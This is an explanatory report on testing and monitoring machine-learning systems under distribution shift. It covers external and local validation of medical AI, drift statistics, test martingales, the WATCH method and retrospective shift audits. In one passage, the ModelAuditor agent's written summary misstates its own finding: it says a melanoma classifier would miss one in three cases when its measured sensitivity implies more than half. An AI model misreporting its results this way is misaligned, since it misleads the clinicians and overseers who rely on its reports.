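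Much of that first score came from overlap between the training and test data. The software cuts each recording into overlapping windows, and at the main setting neighbouring windows share 99.86% of their readings. A random split therefore puts near copies of most test cases into the training set. The random split also did not help in choosing a model. When 16 configurations that never learned the task are excluded, its ranking had almost no correlation with the ranking on a new phone (−0.05) or a new person (−0.11). For example, adding the phone's tilt to the most informative kinds of input raised precision in the random split but lowered it in the two later stages.

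To decide whether a system is ready for use, the researchers train the same configuration many times and take the 5% quantile, the precision that 95% of the runs exceed. That precision must be more than five or ten times what guessing would achieve, depending on the application. They applied the rule retrospectively to the silver mine and to a former uranium mine where they had repeated the first three stages. They do not judge readiness on the random split, which they use only as an upper bound.

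| Test | Training runs | 5% quantile | Ten times chance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver mine, new phone | 299 | 0.949 | 0.105 | Pass |
| Silver mine, new person and phone | 71 | 0.654 | 0.105 | Pass |
| Silver mine, 34 months later | 299 | 0.392 | 0.238 | Pass |
| Uranium mine, new phone | 78 | 0.640 | 0.250 | Pass |
| Uranium mine, new person and phone | 144 | 0.392 | 0.250 | Pass |

The last row pools different configurations because the researchers had no repeated runs of the same configuration. They could reach only 42 of the 95 locations on the return visit, so that stage has a second condition that no more than 27.9% of predictions may name one of the other 53. The 95% quantile was 19.8%, which also passes.

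I would not want a regulator to copy the threshold.

A precision of 0.392 is far better than guessing, but it means about six in ten reported locations were wrong, which is hardly good enough to direct a rescue team. The staged design is more useful than this pass mark.

The repeated runs revealed a risk that an average would have hidden. In one configuration, 34 of 77 runs collapsed during training and then output the same location every time. The mean precision of 0.325 was still far above chance, but the 5% quantile was about 0.0003. A regulator that approves one finished model can test that model directly, so repeated runs matter more if the provider intends to retrain it.

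The return visit also shows why evaluators should break down a loss before explaining it. With the best kind of input, precision over all 95 locations fell from 0.656 to 0.187, a loss of 47 points. Half of this loss arose only because the 53 unreachable locations counted as zero. Changes in the magnetic signals can account for at most 23 points, and probably fewer, because the researchers had to reconstruct the old location markers from plans.

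The full study took 3,237 hours on graphics processors. A minimal version takes 22 hours, or 0.68% of that. It consists of 59 training runs of one configuration with a held-out phone, plus one retest on later recordings. As with the hospitals, 59 is the smallest number that supports a claim about 95% of cases with 95% confidence. These hours cover only computing. Someone also has to return to the mine with a new phone, and for most providers collecting the new data will probably cost more than the training runs. The evidence is also limited, with only two people in each mine and two walks on the return visit.

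### External validation by another organisation

External validation tests the finished system on data from outside the development population. It is most convincing when another organisation runs the test on data the developer has never handled. In one well-known case, performance fell for a sepsis model from Epic, an American supplier of hospital record software. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 (0.5 is chance), based on three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64 (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023, *All models are local*). *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review in which most deep-learning models did worse on external data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

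A pass means that the system worked for one population, in one place, during one period. Youssef and colleagues object that evaluators often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where hospitals will use the system. They cite a test at 179 American facilities of a model that predicts deaths, in which differences in the data significantly affected performance. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) defends the claim in its title on the grounds that patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time.

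### Simulated shifts

An evaluator who has no data from another site can alter the data at hand, for example by darkening images or deleting fields from patient records. The evaluator then measures how performance changes on the same cases, so differences between patients can't distort the comparison. A pass means that the system tolerates those alterations up to the strength tested. Deleting fields is an obvious choice for models that use patient records, because Kopanitsa found a link between missing data and lost calibration.

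Kuhn and Buettner built a software agent, ModelAuditor, that decides which alterations of medical images are realistic for a given case. It prompts the user for the clinical task and the place of use. Two instances of a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then debate which metrics and which of 22 alterations fit the case. The agent runs the tests, by default on a tenth of the data, and writes a report with advice on retraining. An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs about 50 cents.

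In one trial, the user told the agent that rural clinics would use a prize-winning melanoma classifier with smartphone cameras. The agent found that modest changes in brightness cut sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47, that the classifier did best on centred and slightly enlarged lesions, and that it was overconfident. On photographs from other hospitals, with uneven lighting and off-centre lesions, the classifier's AUROC fell by more than 15%. That supports the agent's diagnosis, although it doesn't prove that these features caused the fall. The agent's written summary was less reliable than its measurements. In it, the agent warned that the classifier would miss one in three melanomas, but at a sensitivity of 0.47 it would miss more than half.

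ModelAuditor handles only images. It alters them without changing the correct answers or the frequency of disease, so it cannot reproduce concept shift or label shift. Kuhn and Buettner acknowledge that no catalogue of simulated shifts is complete and that monitoring during use is still necessary.

### Why one pass does not guarantee another

Kuhn and Buettner also retrained models with the alterations the agent recommended and compared them with models trained on AutoAugment, a general-purpose set of image alterations. The scores below come from unfamiliar sites. They are balanced accuracy for the tissue slides and AUROC × 100 for the rest.

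| Images | Model | No alterations | AutoAugment | Agent's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | ResNet-50 | 87.1 | 91.8 | 95.3 |
| Tissue slides | Vision Transformer | 73.8 | 86.4 | 88.4 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 74.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Chest X-rays | Vision Transformer | 71.8 | 77.0 | 77.3 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-50 | 78.7 | 74.8 | 82.3 |
| Skin lesions | Vision Transformer | 80.1 | 68.5 | 80.2 |

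AutoAugment helped every model on slides and X-rays but harmed three of the four on skin lesions. A plausible reason is that colour helps diagnose skin lesions, so training a model to disregard it removes useful information. The agent's advice did better on skin lesions, but its advantage on X-rays was negligible. Each figure averages only three training runs, and some varied widely.

More generally, robustness may not carry over because there are different kinds of shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* describes two: diversity shift, in which new inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover, and correlation shift, in which a misleading association in the training data changes or reverses. Training on darker and brighter X-rays helps with diversity shift but not with correlation shift. A model that has learned to associate a disease with an irrelevant marking on one hospital's films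 may still miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking.

Some robustness carries over from one shift to another. In the silver mine, the ranking of configurations on a new phone agreed closely with the ranking on a new person (a correlation of 0.89). Part of this agreement is built in, because the new-person test also used a new phone. Another possible explanation is that strong models do well everywhere. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) accounts for this by removing the part of each score that familiar performance explains before comparing two unfamiliar tests. In the mine, familiar performance explained almost nothing once the failed configurations were excluded, and the correlation was still 0.82. So a pass on one shift is some evidence about a closely related one, but a regulator shouldn't assume more than that.

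If a rule names a fixed list of tests, providers can therefore train on the listed alterations and pass without becoming more robust to others. A better rule would require the provider to list the changes it can foresee in the intended use and to justify a test for each. An independent tester would then add at least one site that the provider has never seen. A short common list could still help regulators compare products. This approach depends on the provider's description of the intended use, so the regulator has to check that description against the product's instructions and marketing. In the melanoma trial, the agent might well have chosen easier tests if the user had not mentioned smartphones.

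### Repeated local validation

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), a letter in *Nature Medicine*, Youssef and colleagues go further and propose replacing external validation with tests at every place of use. A hospital would first run the model on its own past records. It would then run the model in silent mode, recording the predictions without letting them influence care, and compare them with what happened to the patients. The developer could use these data to adjust the model to the hospital. The hospital would repeat the validation at intervals for as long as it used the model.

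Passing a local test means the model works at that hospital at that time, which is what the hospital most needs to know. The test can also cover local workflow and whether the predictions are useful to staff. Youssef and colleagues argue that a model whose inputs reflect how a hospital delivers care should not be expected to work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

If the hospital adjusts the model, it has to test the adjusted version on cases not used in the adjustment. In *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, Awais and Rehman (2026) also distinguish local validation from local retraining. They think every department should carry out validation, but that retraining will almost always need the vendor's involvement and regulatory review. Their minimum standard for a radiology department is a representative local test set, a defined clinical use, a comparison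 with radiologists' readings or another accepted reference, and a check across the main scanners, protocols and care settings.

A small hospital may not have enough patients to meet even this minimum. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points, it needs about 246 patients who have the disease (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05²). If 2% of patients have it, the hospital needs records from about 12,300 patients, and someone has to establish the correct diagnosis for enough of them to find the 246. A rural hospital with 25 beds could need years to collect that many records.

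### Central or local testing, and who pays

Central testing before approval lets the provider pay once and spread the cost over all its customers. It can also pool enough cases to examine small groups, and it can keep a bad product off the market. Local testing covers each hospital's own scanners, patients and staff, but each hospital has to pay for it.

Hospitals differ greatly in their ability to test AI models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of American hospitals with a response rate of 51%. Among those that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had evaluated all or most. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to have evaluated their models. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health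 in the United States* found that rural projects often lacked the staff, infrastructure and money to validate AI.

Nobody seems to know what local validation alone costs. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* cites one estimate of $1.7 million over five years for four tools, or $425,000 each, but that covers the whole deployment, including labour and service fees. A rule that relied only on local testing would probably lead poorer hospitals to do without AI or to use it without testing it.

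The two kinds of test serve different purposes, and *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* sensibly proposes matching validation to the scope of use. A model for one hospital can go through tests and a silent trial there, while one for wider use also needs testing across institutions. For a product on the general market, a regulator could require a central test at several independent sites and then a short local check before each hospital starts using it.

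The provider is best placed to fund the local check, since it profits from each sale and can spread the cost across large and small customers. It should not run the check or choose the cases, because it has an interest in the result. A provider might still avoid small hospitals whose checks cost more than their contracts are worth. Regional testing services that pool cases from similar small hospitals would reduce that cost, but their results would be less specific to each hospital.

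## Continuous monitoring and its statistical limits

Continuous monitoring continues the local check for as long as a hospital uses the system, so it can in principle detect changes that nobody foresaw. How quickly it detects them depends mostly on how many correct answers the hospital can collect to compare with the system's outputs.

### The parts of a monitor

A monitor consists of a log, a reference period, a statistic and an alarm threshold. For each case, the log should record the inputs, output, model version, decision threshold, site and device, and later the outcome and any treatment given in between. Without the version and site, an analyst can't tell whether a shift in the statistic came from a change in the model or in the patients.

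A monitor compares new data with reference data, and every choice of reference has a drawback. If the reference is the first three months of local use, the monitor can't detect that the system was already performing badly in those months. If it is the provider's validation data, the alarm may go off on the first day and stay on, because the hospital differs from the validation sites. Comparing each month's data with the previous month's can miss a steady decline of half a point a month.

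A monitor raises an alarm when its drift statistic exceeds a threshold, so even a statistic that distinguishes two populations well can miss a shift if the threshold is too high. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for governing medical AI after release, computes a drift score by comparing 34 features of patient records using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With batches of 100 patients, the score separated one hospital's batches from another's almost perfectly. But at the threshold fixed in advance, it flagged all of the second hospital's batches only when they held at least 500 patients.

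### Tests for changed inputs

Input tests need no outcomes, so they can run every day. Banks commonly use the population stability index, which sorts cases into bins and compares each bin's share in the reference data (e) with its share now (a):

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) ln(a_i / e_i).

For the three groups whose shares went from 80%, 15% and 5% to 60%, 15% and 25%, the index is 0.38, well above the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. It would be just as high if the system performed best on the group that grew.

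The index is also unreliable in small samples. When nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, chance alone gives it an average value of roughly (number of bins − 1) / (number of new cases). With 10 bins and 50 cases, that is 0.18, almost at the threshold. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with no drift. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 12 days with 150, and on fewer than 2 days with 200.

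Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the inputs together. A kernel function, k, scores how similar two cases are, and the statistic is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are old cases and y and y′ are new ones. If the two distributions are the same, old cases resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is zero. To judge whether a positive value could be chance, the evaluator shuffles the old and new cases together many times and recalculates. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large. This assumes that cases are independent, and the test is only as sensitive as its kernel. In Singh's simulation, MMD with default settings hardly ever detected a shift of up to 20 years in people's ages. The study's comparison of detectors needs repeating, though, because its MMD tests gave fewer false alarms than a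 5% test should.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) applied MMD to 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario. MMD detected the arrival of COVID-19, with a delay, while the diagnostic model's average AUROC barely changed. Detection depended heavily on sample size. When the researchers raised the proportion of men, a test on 500 images never reached significance, and a test on 4,000 did so only at a 40% increase. A small clinic could need months to take that many X-rays.

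Kore and colleagues sensibly recommend using input tests to prompt re-evaluation of the model. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, describe a suitable case in which a product developed on images from varied equipment ends up mostly in hospitals with poorer equipment. An input test could reveal this shift within weeks.

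### Accuracy estimates without outcomes

Some methods try to estimate accuracy itself from unlabelled data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use the model's confidence. If the model is wrong on 10% of labelled reference cases, for example, they find the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below. The share of new cases below that level is the estimated error rate on the new data. On a range of image and text datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

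The method works if the model's confidence relates to its error in the new data as it did in the old. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct the confidence separately for each class, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. This cut the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks. They mainly considered changes in how images are acquired, where the correct answers stay the same.

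Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every kind of shift. New inputs determine accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(Y|X). Suppose an evaluator's only new information about the earlier diagnostic test is that its rate of positives fell from 17% to 11.4%.

| What the evaluator assumes | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|
| A positive or negative result means the same as before (covariate shift) | 91.8% |
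| The illness is rarer, but the test detects it as well as before (label shift) | 89.8% |
| The illness is as common as before, but sensitivity has fallen to 24% (concept shift) | 83.4% |

More test results would make the 11.4% more precise but wouldn't show which row is true. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the general reason. If two situations produce the same inputs but different correct answers, any rule that uses only the inputs has to behave identically in both, so inputs alone can't reveal concept shift.

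Other approaches replace this assumption with another. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that raises alarms based on disagreement between predictions. The method is designed to ignore harmless shifts, but its guarantees also hold only under stated conditions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied these estimates under strong assumptions about the source of the change, whereas population changes and faulty data often occur together. A provider that relies on estimated accuracy should therefore have to compare it regularly with real outcomes.

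### How long it takes to count errors

When outcomes arrive, the hospital can simply count errors. That requires correct outcomes for a representative sample of cases, and enough of them. Suppose accuracy in the reference period was 90% and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 87%, using one test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The number of labelled cases it needs is

n = [(1.645 √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 √(0.87 × 0.13)) / 0.03]² ≈ 670.

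The 1.645 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labelled cases needed | Weeks at 20 cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1,470 | 73.5 |
| 87% | 670 | 33.5 |
| 85% | 252 | 12.6 |
| 80% | 69 | 3.5 |

If the system handles 1,000 patients a week, a three-point fall in accuracy means 30 additional errors a week, or about 1,000 additional errors before the test is due. Even then, the test has a one-in-five chance of missing the fall.

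Collecting enough labelled cases takes longer for small groups unless the hospital deliberately labels more of their cases. If a group makes up 5% of cases, a random sample of 20 a week contains one of its members on average, and collecting 670 would take almost 13 years. Average performance is a poor substitute for separate scores. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, performance averaged over all diseases moved by less than 3%, while the scores for individual diseases were more likely to show the change.

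### Repeated tests and false alarms

The figures in the table are for a single test, but monitoring involves testing repeatedly. If a hospital runs an independent test at the 5% level every week and nothing changes all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%. After investigating several false alarms, staff may well ignore a real one.

Testing after every new case is common in software monitoring. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of systems for evaluating language models, a rolling test that did this raised false alarms on 75% of stable data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A method designed for continuous testing did so on 3%. Some popular drift detectors also have this problem. According to *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), the detector ADWIN limits the risk of false alarms within each window of data, but the overall risk grows with the number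 of windows.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 52 weekly tests, each test can have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.1%. A test that strict needs about 1,640 labelled cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall to 87%. At 20 cases a week, collecting them takes about 82 weeks, which is longer than the year the correction covers.

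Priye and colleagues used a corrected monitor in their study of systems that answer only when confident. They turned a small share of confident, correct answers into errors and left the inputs unchanged. Their monitor labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points in time. When the change affected 2.5% of these answers, the monitor detected it only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes. A more efficient monitor might have done better, but any method needs a lot of labelled data to detect a change this small.

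### Test martingales

Sequential methods allow an evaluator to look at the data after every case without inflating the false-alarm rate. A test martingale does this with an imaginary bet that performance has got worse. A gambler starts with one euro and stakes all the money on each case. If the reference error rate is 10% and the gambler suspects it has risen to 13%, each error multiplies the money by 0.13/0.10 = 1.3, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.87/0.90 ≈ 0.967. While the error rate remains 10%, the bet is fair, because the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 1.3 + 0.9 × (0.87/0.90) = 1.

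The alarm goes off when the gambler's money, which starts at one euro, reaches a chosen threshold of c euros. If the bet is fair, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1/c, a result known as Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at c euros would end up with more than one euro on average, which is impossible in a fair game. With c = 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

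If the error rate rises to 13% just as the betting starts, the gambler needs roughly 670 cases on average to reach 20 euros, about as many as the single test needs. Detection takes longer if the rise follows a long stable period. After a stable year at 20 cases a week, the gambler typically has about one cent left and would need roughly 960 more cases just to win back the loss.

Monitors that run for years therefore keep restarting the bet. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, tracks the logarithm of the money and resets it to its starting value whenever it would fall below that. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure starts a new bet at every case and adds up the money from all of them. Both react faster to a late change, but they will eventually raise a false alarm, so the guarantee applies to the average time between false alarms.

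This simple bet requires a known error rate, but a conformal test martingale requires only a set of reference cases. It gives each case a strangeness score, such as the distance between the prediction and the correct answer. The p-value of a new case is the share of all scores, including its own, that are at least as large as its own, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Prinster and colleagues use a version in which a bet on small p-values multiplies the money by 1.5 − p. A strange case with p = 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and an ordinary case with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

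### How WATCH distinguishes kinds of shift

A standard conformal martingale reacts to any change in the distribution of its scores, including harmless ones. WATCH, Prinster and colleagues' method, is designed to tolerate mild covariate shift. It runs a second martingale that uses only the inputs, scoring each new case by its distance from its nearest neighbours in the reference data. When that martingale crosses its threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and uses the result to estimate the weights Q(X)/P(X) for the reference cases. If the weights are right and P(Y|X) is unchanged, the p-values are uniformly distributed again and the main martingale does not tend to grow.

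If the main martingale raises an alarm and the inputs-only martingale doesn't, the likely cause is concept shift. If both raise alarms, WATCH's diagnosis is a change in the inputs too severe for reweighting to correct.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on data about Americans' medical spending, with a mild covariate shift after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the correct answer at least 90% of the time, as intended. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not. On photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm when the change was mild or moderate, but did when it was severe and only 30% of the pictures were unaltered.

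They also simulated concept shift and counted the cases between the shift and the alarm, with the lifetime false-alarm rate set at 1%.

| Dataset | WATCH | Standard conformal martingale | Sequential test of prediction misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as the test that tracked how often the intervals missed the correct answer, and tolerating mild shifts barely slowed it. Its advantage was smaller over a method that controls only the average time between false alarms, and the two were practically equal on bicycle rentals. WATCH also needs the correct answers, so if these arrive for 20 cases a week, 116 cases would take nearly six weeks.

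WATCH's diagnosis of what caused an alarm calls for more caution than the alarm itself. The diagnosis was right for each kind of shift in the medical-spending data, but those results are averages over 200 runs, so they don't show how often a single diagnosis would be wrong. If the inputs and P(Y|X) change together, both martingales may react, and WATCH would attribute the problem to the inputs. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that the estimated weights are exactly right. Early versions of the paper omitted another condition, that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. The theorem has since been corrected, and the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

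### When the false-alarm guarantee fails

Conformal martingales assume that the data are exchangeable when there is no distribution shift, meaning every order of the cases is equally likely. Hospital data often violate this assumption, for instance when one patient contributes several records or an infection spreads through a ward.

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) shows that a monitor can far exceed its stated false-alarm rate when the scores it tracks aren't exchangeable. Han and Qu monitored forecasts of electricity, traffic and weather data with a martingale set to a 5% false-alarm rate. It raised an alarm in all 135 runs, although the guarantee allows for only about seven false alarms. Some of the alarms may reflect real changes, since nobody knows whether the data were stable. But the martingale also raised an alarm in all 60 runs on artificial data with no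 drift, where the forecasts were constantly adjusting to recent errors. On exchangeable scores, it did so in at most one run of 60.

An alarm can also be statistically correct but useless in practice. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes simulated shifts that changed the strangeness scores without causing additional misses. A standard conformal martingale raised an alarm in 96.9% of runs, while an alarm that tracked misses directly did so in 0.3%. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies the same principle to credit. Its monitor takes the number of defaults each month as given and checks whether the model's risk scores still fit the loans that default, so a general rise in defaults doesn't trigger an alarm.

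### Predictions that prompt treatment

Even complete outcome records can mislead when a warning prompts treatment that prevents the predicted crisis. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, discuss this feedback problem for a sepsis alert that led doctors to order antibiotics sooner. Untreated patients are not typical, so monitoring only them to avoid the problem can also mislead.

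Suppose a model predicts that a group of patients has a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment, and this is right on average. Half of them look sicker and have a 60% risk, and the other half have a 20% risk. At first doctors treat patients in this group at random, so 40% of the untreated ones deteriorate. Later the doctors learn to treat all the sicker-looking patients and no others. Now only 20% of the untreated patients deteriorate, so the model appears to overestimate the risk although it is as accurate as before. The same effect could hide a real rise in risk.

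Feng and colleagues show that monitoring untreated patients remains valid in two situations, provided that the monitor compares patients with the same predicted risk. In the first, doctors' decisions about which of those patients to treat don't depend on anything else that affects the outcome. In the second, doctors favour sicker patients but always to the same degree, so the bias cancels out when the monitor compares one period with another. The second condition is easier to meet but fails if doctors come to trust the model more, as in the example. Heavy reliance on the model also leaves few untreated high-risk patients to learn from, which delays detection.

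In a test on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, a CUSUM chart raised an alarm about the fixed model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed calibrated. For more dangerous conditions, *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) treats monitoring as a question of cause and effect, which may call for data from an intervention. A hospital could hide the prediction from doctors for a random sample of patients, which may be acceptable for nausea but would be hard to defend for sepsis.

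### Should statistical monitoring be standard?

Dolin and colleagues argue that predictive models in digital health should be monitored with statistical tests, because current monitoring is manual and sporadic and has no known error rates. Their proposal has two stages. The first tests whether the data have changed since before release. If they have, the second tests whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount. The hospital then looks for the patient groups most affected.

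The tolerance is the best part of the proposal because it separates a harmful fall in performance from one that is merely detectable. The order of the stages is harder to defend. If the first stage checks only inputs, it misses concept shift, and the second stage never runs. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept shift, but it needs correct answers, and with those the hospital could test performance directly. Requiring both stages to detect a change also reduces statistical power. If each stage independently has an 80% chance of detecting a harmful change, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

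Under the second stage, a system also passes unless the data show a significant fall in accuracy. A hospital that labels ten cases a year will almost never find one, so its system will keep passing. A regulator could reverse the burden of proof and require evidence that any fall is smaller than τ. If accuracy is still 90% and τ is three points, about 720 labelled cases give an 80% chance of showing this, only slightly more than the 670 needed to detect a three-point fall. Under this rule, a provider that collects too little data would fail the test.

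Dolin and colleagues reject conformal martingales partly because hospital data are rarely exchangeable. But their own tests require independent cases within each period, an assumption that fails for much the same reasons. Their general argument for using tests with known error rates still holds. The performance test should run on a schedule whether or not the inputs have changed, and tests for input changes can help determine when to label more cases.

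### What a rule could require

A provider can satisfy a rule that only requires "continuous monitoring" with an uninformative dashboard. A better rule would require the provider to state the smallest fall in performance its monitor is designed to detect, the chance of a false alarm in a stable year, and how long detection will take. The provider should give the detection time in both weeks and labelled cases, state the probability of detecting the fall within that time, and name the groups the figures cover.

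A regulator could then check the promise with simple arithmetic. If a provider says it will detect a fall from 90% to 87% within four weeks, using 20 labelled cases a week, it will have 80 cases. Even a single test at the 5% level would have only about a 25% chance of detecting that fall. An 80% chance would require about 168 cases a week. The regulator can decide whether to demand the extra labelling, accept a longer delay or settle for detecting only larger falls.

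The labelled cases should include a random sample taken whether or not there has been an alarm. Otherwise, a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged could go unnoticed indefinitely. Where predictions prompt treatment, the provider should also explain how it will judge the outcomes of treated patients.

Han and Qu recommend reporting how often a monitor raises alarms on clean data, and a regulator could require a trial to measure this before release. The provider would replay past records in their original order, because shuffling them would remove the dependence between records that causes false alarms. It would count the alarms, then insert a known number of errors and measure how long the monitor takes to detect them. The plan should also name who responds to an alarm, since in Han and Qu's experiment the automatic response did more damage than the problem it was meant to fix.

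Pooling data across hospitals shortens the delay only for problems they share. Twenty hospitals that each label 20 cases a week would collect 670 in less than two weeks. But if accuracy falls by three points at just one of them, pooled accuracy falls by only 0.15 points, which would take years to detect. A small hospital may therefore have no affordable way to detect a moderate fall in accuracy at its own site within a few months, and the provider should have to disclose this before the hospital buys the system.

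## Retrospective audits of how a system performed under shift

In a shift audit, an auditor examines a past period to find out why a system's performance changed. A monitor has to raise alarms as events happen, often before anyone knows the correct answers. The auditor can use outcomes that arrived months late, test several explanations on the same records and ask staff when the laboratory changed its methods, but any harm the audit reveals has already happened. An audit can also follow up an alarm. For example, the WATCH monitor of Prinster and colleagues provides a preliminary diagnosis of the cause, which an auditor can check against complete records.

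Researchers have proposed such audits under several names. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) calls for recurring assessment of medical AI, with performance measured in a "time-resolved manner". *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compares a model's results on stored records with its results in live use. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) recommends a "root-cause analysis" when a model behaves differently after a major IT update. Owotogbe and colleagues describe robustness auditing, which also covers deliberate attacks. The recurring local validation that Youssef and colleagues call for is similar, but it mainly checks whether a model still works, while a shift audit must also explain why a model stopped working.

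### From the claim to the records

The auditor must first fix the claim being tested, the audit period, the definition of the outcome, the groups and the reference data, all before anyone sees results. For example, the audit might test a guarantee of 80% accuracy in each of three groups over the twelve months the guarantee covers. An auditor who can choose the start date after seeing the results can make a decline appear or hide one.

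Next, the auditor recovers the inputs, outputs, model versions, decision thresholds and outcomes. How this is done can change the result, as Ötles and colleagues found at the University of Michigan. Their model predicts which inpatients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection. They had tested it on records from the hospital's research database, and then ran it live for a year without showing staff the scores. Afterwards they extracted the same year's records from the research database and ran the model on those.

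| Data | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live data | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of the change of year, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of the change of data source. The change of year raised AUROC by 0.005 and the live data lowered it by 0.016, for an overall fall of 0.011. By contrast, nearly all of the deterioration in the Brier score came from the change of year.

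An auditor who had only the research database would have concluded that the model ranked patients slightly better than it had the year before. The differences in AUROC are well within sampling error, so this example illustrates the method more than it proves a decline. But the live data clearly differed from the database. Of the model's 8,070 input features, 77% had a different value at least once, and 20% differed more than 1% of the time. When the researchers replaced the live medication histories with those from the database, AUROC over the first half of the study rose from 0.769 to 0.787. The hospital therefore has to keep the inputs as the system received them, before anyone corrects or completes the record.

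The auditor then tests for shift, using the same statistics as a monitor but on a complete dataset. Ötles and colleagues compared each feature between the two years, with a Bonferroni correction, and found that 116 had changed significantly, mostly medications and locations within the hospital. The auditor can use such a list to decide where to look, but a feature can change a lot without affecting predictions. So the auditor also recomputes performance by group, site and period, with a margin of error for each figure.

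### Dividing a fall in performance

When performance has fallen and the inputs have also changed, the next step is to work out how much of the fall comes from the new inputs and how much from a new relation between inputs and correct answers. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed a method for separating the two effects.

Let R_P(x) be the average loss on cases with input x in the reference period, and R_Q(x) the same in the audit period. An auditor can compare the two only for kinds of case that occur in both periods. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

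s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x in the two periods. The change in average loss is then the sum of three terms:

E_Q[loss] − E_P[loss] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

As an example, take a hospital that used a system on surgical and medical patients and later extended it to intensive care.

| Patients | Share before | Share after | Share in S | Error before | Error after |
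|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical | 60% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Medical | 40% | 40% | 50% | 15% | 25% |
| Intensive care | 0% | 30% | 0% | none treated | 35% |

The average error rose from 9% to 22%. Applying the old error rates to the shared mix of patients gives an average error of 10%, so one point of the rise comes from a shift towards patients who were already harder to classify. Applying the new error rates to the same mix gives 15%, so five points come from the changed relation among medical patients. The remaining seven points come from intensive care patients, who are more common in the new data than in the shared mix.

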